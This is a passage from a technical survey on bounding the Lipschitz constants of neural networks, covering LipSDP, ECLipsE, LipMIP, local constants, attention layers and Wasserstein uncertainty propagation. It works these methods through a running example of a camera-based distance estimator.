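In the two-neuron network, the first layer multiplies x by 1 and by −1, and the second layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, twice the true constant. If ten copies of this network run one after another, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The true constant is still 1, because no copy has a slope above 1 and a positive input passes through all ten unchanged.

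The product is attained only if each layer's most stretched output points along the next layer's most sensitive direction and the activations in between preserve that alignment. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that, for random directions and wide layers, the activation slopes between 0 and 1 that preserve the most length along the next layer's most sensitive direction keep only about 1/π of it. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers in between, so the product could be too large by a factor of π⁴ ≈ 97. This assumes that each layer stretches one direction far more than any other. The directions in real networks are also not independent, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the largest improvement anyone could hope for.

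### LipSDP: using the slope range of each activation

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at once with a method called LipSDP. It uses the fact that when the input of any ReLU neuron changes by v, its output changes by some q between 0 and v, so q(v − q) is never negative.

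Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by u. The neurons' inputs then differ by v = W₀u and the network's outputs by W₁q. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

‖W₁q‖² − ρ‖u‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ qᵢ(vᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0 for every u and q.

For a real network the sum cannot be negative, so the inequality forces ‖W₁q‖² ≤ ρ‖u‖². That makes √ρ an upper bound on L. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in u and q, so the condition holds exactly when the matrix

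M = [ −ρI , W₀ᵀT ; TW₀ , W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ], with T = diag(λ₁, λ₂, …),

has no positive eigenvalue. (The semicolon separates the two rows.) The entries of M are linear in ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers find the global optimum. Deeper networks need one larger matrix that covers the neurons of all layers.

In the two-neuron network, v₁ = u, v₂ = −u and the output changes by q₁ − q₂. Setting both multipliers to 2 and ρ to 4 turns the left-hand side into

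−(q₁ − q₂ − 2u)² − 2(q₁ + q₂)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore returns at most √4 = 2. It cannot return less, because q₁ = u and q₂ = −u satisfy both slope conditions and change the output by 2u. That would require both neurons to be active, one for x above 0 and the other for x below −1. No input does this, but the slope conditions do not rule it out. The same argument applies to the chain of ten, where any method that uses only slope ranges must return at least 1,024.

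LipSDP has three versions. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which makes it faster but its bound looser. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as the most accurate of the three.

LipSDP-Network is not valid. Consider h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which clips x to the range from 0 to 1 and so has L = 1. Its theorem permits T = ½ · [ 1 , −1 ; −1 , 1 ]. Both neurons multiply x by the same weight, so TW₀ = 0, and W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T = 0 too. M then contains −ρ in one corner and zeros everywhere else, so the condition holds for any positive ρ, and the theorem implies that h is constant. The theorem fails because its pair condition requires two neurons to change their outputs equally whenever their inputs change equally, which is false if their biases differ. *A Scalable Approach for Safe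 and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the theorem for diagonal T only, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) lists only the Neuron and Layer versions, which are the ones an engineer should use.

The run times grow quickly with width. On a 9-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each, 50,000 in total, in about 12 minutes. But they had to cut the network into pieces of five layers and multiply the pieces' constants, which has the same weakness as the layer-norm product. If each of the hundred pieces has a bound 10% too high, the total is too high by a factor of about 14,000.

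### Solving the program one layer at a time

In the large matrix for a deep network, only neighbouring layers share non-zero blocks. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this to split the constraint into smaller ones without any loss of accuracy. *ECLipsE* (2024), also by Xu and Sivaranjani, goes through the layers in order instead. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, ordinary block elimination turns the large condition into a recursion. Number the weight matrices from W₁ to W_N and let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix of layer i's multipliers. Then

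M₀ = I,
Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

Every Mᵢ must be positive definite. At the last layer, F is the largest number for which M_{N−1} − F·W_NᵀW_N has no negative eigenvalue, and the bound on L is √(1/F).

ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each Λᵢ, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. ECLipsE-Fast, a faster variant, uses a single number λ per layer, given by a closed formula. If s is the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, then λ = 2/s makes the guaranteed lower bound on the eigenvalues of Mᵢ as large as possible. In the two-neuron network, s = 2 and λ = 1. Along the direction (1, −1), M₁ has eigenvalue ½ and W₂ᵀW₂ has eigenvalue 2, so F = ¼ and the bound is again 2.

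The layer-norm product passes one number from each layer to the next. The recursion can give a tighter bound because it passes a matrix, which records how much the earlier layers have stretched each direction. Its bound can still be looser than LipSDP's because it fixes each Λᵢ before it reaches the later layers.

In practice, the loss of tightness seems to be small. Xu and Sivaranjani report estimates comparable to those of other methods, computed much faster, and according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The same paper covers EP-LipSDP, which recasts LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound.

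LipSDP runs in polynomial time, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so Xu and Sivaranjani overstate its computation when they describe it as exponential in depth. But the 2025 paper also concludes that all methods of this kind scale much worse than the product of the layers' norms.

Convolutions are a particular problem for the distance network in the running example, because ECLipsE has to unroll each one into a fully connected layer. On an image with a million pixels, a first layer with 16 channels at full resolution has 16 million neurons, 320 times as many as the largest network in Fazlyab and colleagues' timings. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks and better treatment of convolutions to future work.

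### Searching the activation patterns

A method can return 1 for the two-neuron network only if it considers which neurons can be active together. Only the first neuron is active when x is above 0, neither is active between −1 and 0, and only the second is active below −1. The slopes in these regions are 1, 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound of 2 comes from assuming that both neurons can be active at once, which doesn't happen for any input.

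Each activation pattern of a ReLU network gives one linear piece, and L is the largest gradient norm over these pieces (or the largest Jacobian norm, if the network has several outputs). *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) writes L as a maximum over masks, which are lists of zeros and ones that record which neurons are active, and includes only the masks that some input produces.

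Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding L exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With a single output, the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight. Its squared length is a convex quadratic function of the mask, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of a cube whose 2ⁿ corners are the possible masks for n neurons. Maximising such a function over a cube is NP-hard, and Scaman and Virmaux choose weights that make finding L equivalent to this problem.

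The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that in the L1 and L∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of nearly d, where d is the size of the network's description. The proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. The result is for the worst case, so a bound can still be tight on a particular network.

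Their own method, LipMIP, finds the exact constant with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Choose a bounded region of inputs with flat sides, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and compute bounds on every neuron's input over that region.
2. Give each neuron a variable that is 1 if it is active and 0 if not, with linear constraints that tie this variable to the neuron's input.
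3. Write backpropagation as further linear constraints, in which each variable passes a gradient on or blocks it.
4. Maximise the norm of the resulting gradient with a standard solver.

The solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound. Letting the 0/1 variables take fractional values also gives a valid upper bound, which is faster to compute but looser.

LipMIP's running time is exponential in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to handle large image classifiers. It also works in the L1 and L∞ norms, while the ambiguity set on images in the running example uses L2. The exact L∞ constant is a valid bound for L2, but with a million pixels it can be up to 1,000 times too large. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) replaces the activation constraints with quadratic ones and gives conditions under which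 its bounds equal the exact constant. For local constants, *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tightens a semidefinite program with constraints that describe ReLU more accurately and tests whether the answer is exact, but the programs become intractable at hundreds of neurons.

### Sampled gradients, and how large the gaps are

The gradient norm at any input where the network is differentiable is a lower bound on L. An upper bound divided by the largest gradient norm found is therefore the largest factor by which the upper bound can overestimate L. If the layer-norm product is 1,000 and a search finds a gradient of norm 40, the product is at most 25 times too large.

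Sampled gradients can be wrong. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets ReLU's slope there to 0. This affects only inputs that lie exactly on a kink. Random sampling is also a weak way to find the steepest region. Luo and colleagues describe maximising the gradient norm with an optimiser instead, but this needs a network with second derivatives. A ReLU network has a constant gradient on each of its linear pieces, so the gradient norm is flat there and gives the optimiser no direction to move in.

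Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to compare other estimators with the exact Lipschitz constant on two networks. The first had 60 hidden neurons in three layers and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of small digit images. They computed its constant over inputs that differ from an image by at most 0.1 in each pixel. The second had ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons and was trained on synthetic data. They computed its constant over its whole input range, the unit cube. Each ratio below is the estimate divided by the exact constant.

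| Method | Answer | Digits: ratio | Digits: time | Synthetic: ratio | Synthetic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.58 | 0.3 s | 0.67 | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER (extrapolates from sampled gradients) | no guarantee | 0.63 | 21 s | 1.28 | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| LipMIP with fractional variables | upper bound | 1.39 | 0.2 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
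| LipSDP | upper bound | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | 3.13 | under 1 ms | 10.97 | under 1 ms |

The synthetic network's results are a better guide to how loose global bounds are than the digit results, which compare global estimates with a constant for a small region. Some of the excess on the synthetic network still comes from converting L2 bounds to another norm, which is why Jordan and Dimakis multiplied the product of the layers' norms by the square root of the input dimension. They also found that the estimators' errors grew during training, so an estimator that is accurate on random weights may be inaccurate on the trained network.

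Fazlyab and colleagues make a much stronger claim for LipSDP, that its bounds almost coincide with the true constant on five-hidden-layer networks for MNIST. Their evidence is that the bounds lie close to ‖W_ℓ ⋯ W₁W₀‖₂, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a naive lower bound. But for a ReLU network this norm can exceed the true constant. In the two-neuron network, the weights multiply to 2 and the true constant is 1. The formula gives the constant the network would have if every activation had slope 1 at the same time, and there may be no input for which this happens. The agreement does show that LipSDP comes close to the best bound available from weights and slope ranges alone.

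The later comparisons do not show how loose the bounds are. Even when ECLipsE's bound is nearly as tight as LipSDP's, both could be far above L, as they are in the two-neuron network. Xu and Sivaranjani compare their newer method with actual gradients, but only for its local version, whose bounds approach the true gradient norm as the input region shrinks. Nobody can compute the exact global constant for a large network, so an engineer can only measure the ratio of the bound to the steepest gradient found.

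### Attention layers

All of these methods assume that a finite L exists. Dot-product attention, the central operation in a transformer, has no finite L if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Luo and colleagues credit the proof to Kim and colleagues (2021).

Attention takes a sequence of tokens, which in an image model are usually vectors representing image patches. It replaces each token with a weighted average of linear transformations of all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of inner-product scores between tokens.

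A case with three tokens shows what goes wrong. Let the tokens be the single numbers 0, c and −c, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token scores 0 against every token, so it gives each a weight of ⅓, and its output is 0. If it moves from 0 to a small t, its scores against the other two become tc and −tc, and the weight shifts towards c. The output then changes at a rate of

⅓ + ⅔c².

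At c = 10 the rate is 67, and at c = 100 it is 6,667. No single constant covers every c.

If the tokens stay within a fixed radius, a finite Lipschitz constant exists. Luo and colleagues review several bounds on it. Hu and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the sequence length n, and Castin and colleagues' bound grows with √n. Both also grow with the square of the radius, and the three-token example shows that this quadratic growth is unavoidable.

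Many transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size, before each attention layer. This arrangement is called pre-LN, and it keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed radius. Le and colleagues use it to bound a whole transformer with H blocks:

L ≤ L_head · L_emb · ∏ (1 + L_LN L_MHA)(1 + L_LN L_FFN).

The product runs over the blocks. L_emb and L_head are the constants of the first and last layers, and L_LN, L_MHA and L_FFN are those of layer normalisation, attention and the small feed-forward network in each block. A further factor depends on the norms. Each L_MHA grows like √n, so the bound grows like n^(H/2).

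A camera image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in patches of 20 by 20 gives n = 2,500 tokens. With H = 12 blocks, the factor n^(H/2) is 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰, before the other constants are included. Layer normalisation increases the bound further. It divides each token by its standard deviation, with a small number added to prevent division by zero. When that number is 10⁻⁵, a common setting, the slope reaches about 316 for tokens whose entries are nearly equal. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound this large is useless to a planner that needs to know the distance to the car ahead within a few metres.

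### The running example

If the distance network is convolutional and the product of its layer norms is 1,000, the error ball has a radius of 100 m and, as before, rules out almost nothing.

Suppose a tighter method gives an upper bound of 50 on L, and 50 is the true value. The product was then 20 times too large, which is not unusual. By the 1/π estimate, three activation layers could account for a factor of 31. With the tighter bound, the error ball has a radius of 5 m, and the average error cannot exceed 5.003 m.

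That still leaves the planner without a usable guarantee. Moving probability mass from an error of 0 to an unsafe error of 6 m adds 6 m to the W₁ distance per unit of mass, so a W₁ radius of 5 m allows about five in six estimates to be unsafe. A better solver would not help, because 50 is the true Lipschitz constant. The engineer may be able to discover the problem with little compute, before working out a tight bound. If a search finds one image where the gradient has norm 40, no global bound can bring the radius below 4 m.

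## Local Lipschitz constants and probability mass that moves far

The global constant of 50 in the running example comes from the steepest part of the whole image space, where images may look nothing like a road. A local Lipschitz constant L_r covers only inputs within distance r of a given point, so it can be much smaller. Suppose the engineer finds that L_r = 8 for r = 5 around every recorded image. For a W_1 input ball of radius 0.1, the correct radius for the planner's error ball is 2 m. Multiplying 0.1 by 8 gives 0.8 m, which is too small.

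### How to compute a local constant

A ReLU neuron has slope 1 throughout the region if its input stays positive there, and slope 0 if its input stays negative. The slope is uncertain only for neurons whose input can change sign. Local methods therefore bound each neuron's input over the region to narrow its range of slopes. They then bound the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's slopes, over the remaining combinations of neuron slopes.

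The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1) has a global constant of 1, but any method that uses only slope ranges returns 2. On small regions the same kind of method does better:

| Region for x | Input of the neuron ReLU(x) | Input of the neuron ReLU(−x − 1) | Bound from slope ranges | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | −4 to −2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.9 to −0.1 | −0.9 to −0.1 | −0.9 to −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
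| −1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row both neurons are undecided, so the bound is as loose as the global one.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, is an early method of this kind. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over the neurons. Each active neuron adds the product of its weight on that pixel and its weight on the output. Neurons that are always active add a fixed total C, and neurons that are always inactive add nothing. An undecided neuron, which may be active or inactive, adds either its product or nothing. The slope therefore lies between C plus all the negative undecided products and C plus all the positive ones, and its absolute value is at most that of the end further from zero. (Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip in their review but leave out the absolute values, so for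 a slope between −6 and −4 their formula gives a bound of −4 instead of 6.) Fast-Lip then combines the bounds for all pixels into one norm. The result is loose because the worst cases for different pixels may need different neurons to be active.

Later work passed tighter bounds through the layers. Xu and Sivaranjani cite Shi and colleagues (2022) for such local constants in the L∞ norm and for combining them with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one.

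Xu and Sivaranjani's own method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, works in the L2 norm, which the running example also uses. It extends the ECLipsE recursion, in which a matrix Mᵢ carries information from each layer to the next. For an image c and a radius r, it goes through the layers in order:

1. Run the network on c and record the input of every neuron.
2. Bound how fast each neuron's input can change with the image. For neuron j in layer i, this rate is the square root of the j-th diagonal entry of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.
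3. Multiply the rate by r. The neuron's input stays within that distance of its value at c.
4. Find the smallest slope α and the largest slope β of the activation function over that interval.
5. Choose the layer's multipliers Λᵢ using these slopes, compute Mᵢ and go on to the next layer.

The last layer then gives the bound in the same way as in ECLipsE.

In the first layer M₀ is the identity, so the rate in step 2 is the length of the neuron's row of weights. Computing the first layer's ranges requires no information about slopes, and each later range depends only on earlier ones, so the final bound is valid.

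LipSDP's semidefinite program requires each neuron to satisfy q(v − q) ≥ 0, where v and q are the changes in the neuron's input and output. If the neuron's slopes over the region lie in a narrower range, between α and β, the condition becomes (q − αv)(βv − q) ≥ 0. When α = β, this forces q = αv, so the neuron is linear over the region.

Step 4 needs correct slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani correctly define β as the largest slope over the interval, but their formula for tanh is wrong when the interval contains 0. For inputs between −1 and 1, it gives 0.42 for both α and β, as if the neuron were linear, but the slope of tanh at 0 is 1. An engineer who uses the formula can get a Lipschitz constant that is too small, which makes the output ball invalid.

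The method has three versions. Acc chooses one multiplier per neuron, and Fast chooses one per layer. CF also uses one per layer but computes it with a closed-form formula, as ECLipsE-Fast does. To use this formula, CF replaces every positive α by 0. It therefore treats a neuron that is always active as if its slope could be anything from 0 to 1, and loses much of the benefit of a small region.

### What happens as the region shrinks

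Xu and Sivaranjani tested how their bounds change with r on networks with random weights, five inputs, two outputs and 128 neurons per layer. The activation was LeakyReLU, which has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.01 for negative ones. These are the bounds from Acc:

| Radius of the region | 5 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| no limit (product of layer norms) | 67.0 | 30,700,000,000 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 1,800,000 |
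| 1 | 9.18 | 938,000 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 84,700 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 0.0090 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.0021 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| gradient norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 |

The gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant, so an upper bound that matches it is exact to the precision shown. The CF bound never matches it. Even at the smallest radius, the CF bound is 10.3 for the 5-layer network and about 600,000 for the 30-layer network.

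Xu and Sivaranjani write that their estimates fall steadily as the region shrinks, but for 30 layers the bound rises slightly between 1/125 and 1/625. They prove that narrower slope ranges can't loosen the bound from the full semidefinite program, but the layer-by-layer version has no such guarantee. An engineer can keep the smaller figure, since a bound for a region also holds for any smaller region inside it.

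The drop by a factor of about nine million between radius 1/5 and 1/25 is weak evidence about useful networks, because a network with a constant of 0.009 over a region returns almost the same output everywhere in it. The same thing happened in twelve of twenty larger random networks, tested with 30 to 70 layers and a region of radius 1, where the local bound from Acc was below 0.01. In the other eight, the local bound was between 0.15 and 2.2 times a global bound from LipSDP, and in five of them it was larger than the global bound.

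Results from a trained network are a better guide. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a classifier with three hidden layers to at least 98% accuracy on the MNIST digits and ran Fast around individual digits. For one digit, the bound fell substantially only when the region was very small. It was 78.7 at radius 1/2, 78.6 at 1/8, 74.4 at 1/16, 44.6 at 1/64 and 16.3 at 1/256. A radius of 1/8 allows a change of about 0.0045 in every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image, and a radius of 5 allows a change of 0.005 in every pixel of a million-pixel image. By this rough comparison, a drop from 50 to 8 at radius 5 is optimistic.

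The engineer also needs one region for every recorded image. For a network with 30 layers of 100 neurons, computing one region on a laptop took 321 seconds with Acc and 0.9 seconds with CF. At those rates, 10,000 images would take about five weeks with Acc or two and a half hours with CF, and those networks had only five inputs.

### When the local constant is enough

A local constant can replace the global one if the ambiguity set is a W_∞ ball of radius ε ≤ r. Some coupling then matches every centre image c with an image within ε of it. Both lie in the region around c, so their outputs differ by at most L_r times the distance between them. The rest of the proof of the Lipschitz rule is unchanged and gives an output radius of L_r·ε, which is 0.8 m in the running example.

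Certificates for image classifiers use the same fact. If the predicted class's score leads every other score by at least m, no change to the image smaller than both r and m/(√2·L_r) can alter the prediction. The limit r is needed because L_r applies only within that distance. On an MNIST network trained to have small gradients, Xu and Sivaranjani certified an average distance 6.14 times as large with local bounds as with the product of the layer norms.

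A W_p ball with finite p allows up to (ε/r)ᵖ of the mass to move further than r, which takes it out of the region. For a W_1 ball with ε = 0.1 and r = 5, that is up to 2% of the images.

The two-neuron network shows how badly multiplying the input radius by L_r can fail. Suppose all of the centre's mass is at −0.5, where the network is flat within a distance of 0.4. Then L_r is 0, and so is the resulting output radius. But moving 1% of the mass from −0.5 to 9.5 shifts the input distribution by 0.1 in W_1 and changes 1% of the outputs from 0 to 9.5, which shifts the output distribution by 0.095.

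### A bound that covers mass leaving the region

The proof of the Lipschitz rule compares only pairs in which one member comes from the centre distribution. It never compares two arbitrary images. So the engineer needs only a slope bound from each centre point c, meaning a number s such that

‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ s · ‖x − c‖ for every input x.

A local Lipschitz constant and the module's output range D, the largest distance between any two of its outputs, are enough to find a valid radius for the output ambiguity set. There are two cases.

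- If x is within distance r of c, the output changes by at most L_r · ‖x − c‖.
- If x is further away than r, the output changes by at most D. Since ‖x − c‖/r is then above 1, D is less than (D/r) · ‖x − c‖.

The slope bound is therefore s = max(L_r, D/r). Push the best coupling of P and Q through f as before, and every output move is at most s times as long as the input move behind it. This gives

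W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ max(L_r, D/r) · W_p(P, Q)

for every p, as long as L_r holds around every point of the centre. A W_p ball of radius ε maps into one of radius max(L_r, D/r)·ε.

In the running example, the distance estimate always lies between 0 and 100 m, so D = 100 and D/r = 20. The slope bound is max(8, 20) = 20, and the constant for the error is max(20, 1) = 20. The error ball therefore has a radius of 20 × 0.1 = 2 m, whereas the global constant gives 5 m and using L_r alone would give 0.8 m.

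No smaller factor is guaranteed to hold if we know only L_r, r and D. Suppose the network estimates 0 m at the centre images, and its estimate jumps to 100 m just outside each region. Moving one image in fifty a little more than 5 units uses up the whole radius of 0.1, and the average change in the estimate is 100/50 = 2 m.

This helps only if the region is large. Below r = 2, D/r is above 50, so the global constant gives a better bound however small L_r is. This rules out the smallest regions, where the computed bounds looked best. At r = 5, a better solver that lowered L_r from 8 to 4 would not reduce the output radius, because D/r is already the larger term. At r = 12.5, the output radius could fall to 0.8 m, but only if L_r were still 8 on that much larger region. Because L_r can only grow with r while D/r falls, the engineer should compute L_r for several radii and keep the radius with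 the smallest max(L_r, D/r).

An engineer who also has the global bound of 50 can do slightly better. The estimate can change by at most 40 m inside the region. Covering the remaining 60 m at a slope of 50 takes another 1.2 units of distance, so a change of 100 m needs a move of at least 6.2. The slope bound falls to 100/6.2 ≈ 16.1 and the error radius to 1.61 m. The running example keeps 20, which needs no global constant. (The slope bound can also differ between centre points. For instance, an estimate of 30 m can change by at most 70 m.)

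Clipping can bound the output of a network that has no natural output range. It never moves two outputs further apart, so it does not increase L_r. The limits have to be wide enough to keep the estimates the planner needs.

The order of the input ball matters a great deal. For p above 1, an engineer who needs only the W_1 radius of the error ball can treat near and far mass separately. The average change in the error is at most L_r·ε from a constant of 8 applied to every move, plus D for each unit of mass that leaves the region:

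W_1 radius of the error ball ≤ L_r·ε + D·(ε/r)ᵖ.

| Input ball of radius 0.1 | Largest share of images that can move further than 5 | W_1 radius of the error ball |
|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 2 in 100 | 2 m |
| W_2 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.84 m |
| W_∞ | none | 0.8 m |

For the W_1 ball, the formula would give 2.8 m, so the table uses the slope bound instead. A W_2 ball gives almost the same answer as a W_∞ ball, but it leaves out some of the rare, large camera faults that a W_1 ball includes. An engineer who expects such faults therefore cannot choose W_2 just to get a smaller number.

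### What long moves add to the worst case

Le and colleagues bound the worst average loss of a ReLU classifier over a W_1 ball from both sides. The loss is a standard training loss such as cross-entropy, and the labels stay fixed while the images move. If the ball has radius ε, then

average loss at the centre + aε ≤ worst average loss ≤ average loss at the centre + bε.

In the L2 norm, b is √2 times the network's global Lipschitz constant. The constant a is the fastest rate at which one class's score can increase relative to another's along a ray that stays within one linear piece of the network.

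The lower bound comes entirely from mass that moves far. Moving a small fraction ε/t of the images a distance t in that direction raises their loss by about a·t for large t, so the average loss rises by about (ε/t)·(a·t) = aε. The two bounds are equal if the steepest direction in the network also stays in its linear piece forever. Le and colleagues show this in a small network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden neurons.

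This argument requires unbounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not show that moving mass can do this much damage in a real camera image. The argument also fails in the running example because the output range is limited, so no move can change the estimate by more than 100 m.

Le and colleagues also give a version for networks with smooth activations, where a is the fastest rate at any input. This lower bound, aε, is false as stated, because a network with bounded scores has a bounded loss, while aε grows without limit as ε grows. The fastest rate may occur only in a small region that is not worth moving any centre point to.

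Their own example of a loose Lipschitz bound shows the same effect. The centre puts all its mass at x = 2, and the loss is |x| up to |x| = 1 and ½|x| + ½ beyond that. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is 1, so the standard bound allows the average loss to rise by ε, twice the true maximum of ε/2. The loss has a slope of magnitude 1 only between −1 and 1, where it is lower than at 2, so moving mass there doesn't raise the average.

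A planner who needs the whole ball of output distributions must also count decreases in the loss. Moving from x = 2 to x = 0 lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0, or 0.75 per unit of distance, which is the steepest change from that point. The output ball therefore needs a radius of 0.75ε, which is smaller than the Lipschitz rule's ε but larger than the ε/2 that is right for the average loss.

Le and colleagues then measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when the ball changes from W_∞ to W_1 at the same radius. They took published networks trained to resist small pixel changes and searched each ball for a distribution with low accuracy. Distance is the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The W_∞ column uses AutoAttack, a standard set of tests that changes each image by at most the radius.

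| Images and network | Radius | Accuracy without a shift | W_∞ ball | W_2 ball | W_1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 27.38% | 15.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 46.46% | 32.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 10.85% | 6.71% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 30.96% | 17.96% |

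All the shifted figures come from searches, so the true worst case in each ball may be lower. The W_1 ball contains the W_∞ ball, so some fall was certain, but the containment doesn't determine its size. A W_∞ ball gives every image the same allowance, including images that would need a larger change to be misclassified and images that the network already gets wrong. In a W_1 ball, the allowance those images don't use can go to others.

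On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the W_1 shift moved images by at most 8/255 on average and turned 69% of them from right to wrong, so those 69% moved by at most 1.44 times the radius on average. The drop from 55.54% to 15.23% is therefore evidence that mass beyond the radius matters, but it does not come from a few images moving very far. Classifiers are especially sensitive to moves beyond the radius because an image that barely crosses the boundary between two classes counts as a full error.

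Le and colleagues point out that most Lipschitz certificates cover a W_1 ball, while most attacks change each image by at most ε. A gap between a certificate and an attack may therefore come partly from looseness in the certificate and partly from the attack searching a much smaller set. An engineer who checks the 2 m error ball by changing every image by at most 0.1 would never see an average change above 0.8 m, and might wrongly conclude that the local constant was enough.

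## Bounds that account for where the probability lies, layer by layer

The slope bound of 20 in the running example has to hold at every recorded image, so a few steep images set the radius for all of them. Suppose the engineer computes a separate slope bound for each image and gets 2 for 99.9% of them and 20 for the other 0.1%. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that weights the steep images by their probability, which cuts the radius in this example from 2 m to 0.3 m.

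### Theorem 5.1

The method takes a W_p ball of radius ε around a centre P and a map f, and has four steps.

1. Choose finitely many points c₁, …, c_N and divide the input space into one region per point. Move all of the centre's mass in region k to c_k. Call this mass π_k, and let δ be the p-th root of the average p-th power of the moves.
2. For each point, find two non-negative numbers α_k and β_k such that, for every input x, ‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖ᵖ ≤ α_k · ‖x − c_k‖ᵖ + β_k.
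3. Run the network on each point. The new centre puts mass π_k on f(c_k).
4. Let α_max be the largest α_k. The new radius is

(α_max · (ε + δ)ᵖ + π₁β₁ + … + π_Nβ_N)^(1/p).

Figueiredo and colleagues prove this with Lagrangian duality, but the coupling argument behind the Lipschitz rule is enough. By the triangle inequality, any Q in the ball lies within ε + δ of the finite centre. The best coupling matches each input x from Q with some point c_k. After f, the average p-th power of the distance between matched outputs is at most the average of α_k‖x − c_k‖ᵖ + β_k. The average of the first term is at most α_max(ε + δ)ᵖ, since no α_k exceeds α_max. The average of the second equals the sum of π_kβ_k, because every coupling matches mass π_k with c_k.

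The formula uses the largest α but the average β. A shift can use its whole transport budget to move mass from the steepest point, so that point's α has to apply to the whole budget. But no shift can change how much of the centre's mass sits at that point, so its β is weighted by π_k. A steep point with little mass therefore adds less to the bound if the engineer gives it a large β and a small α.

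Setting every α_k to Lᵖ and every β_k to 0 recovers the Lipschitz rule, with radius L(ε + δ). (A footnote in the paper sets α_k = L instead. With p = 2 and L above 1, that makes the radius too small.)

### The running example

Here p is 1, and δ is 0 because the centre already consists of recorded images. The images with slope bound 2 get α = 2 and β = 0. For the steep ones, the estimate can never change by more than 100 m, so β = 100 m lets α fall to 0. The radius is

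2 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.3 m,

compared with 20 × 0.1 = 2 m when every image has to use the steepest slope bound. Because α_max = 2 is above 1, shifts in the true distances do not enlarge this radius, so 0.3 m is also the radius of the error ball, and the average error cannot exceed 0.303 m.

A slope bound of 2 is a strong assumption, because it means that an estimate of 0 m cannot become 100 m unless the image moves at least 50 units, which is a change of 0.05 in every pixel. The digit classifier that Xu and Sivaranjani tested showed almost no local advantage even at changes a tenth as large. The 0.3 m is therefore what the method can achieve with good slope bounds, which the engineer still has to find.

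The β term does not shrink with the input radius, so the trade pays off only if the ball is big enough:

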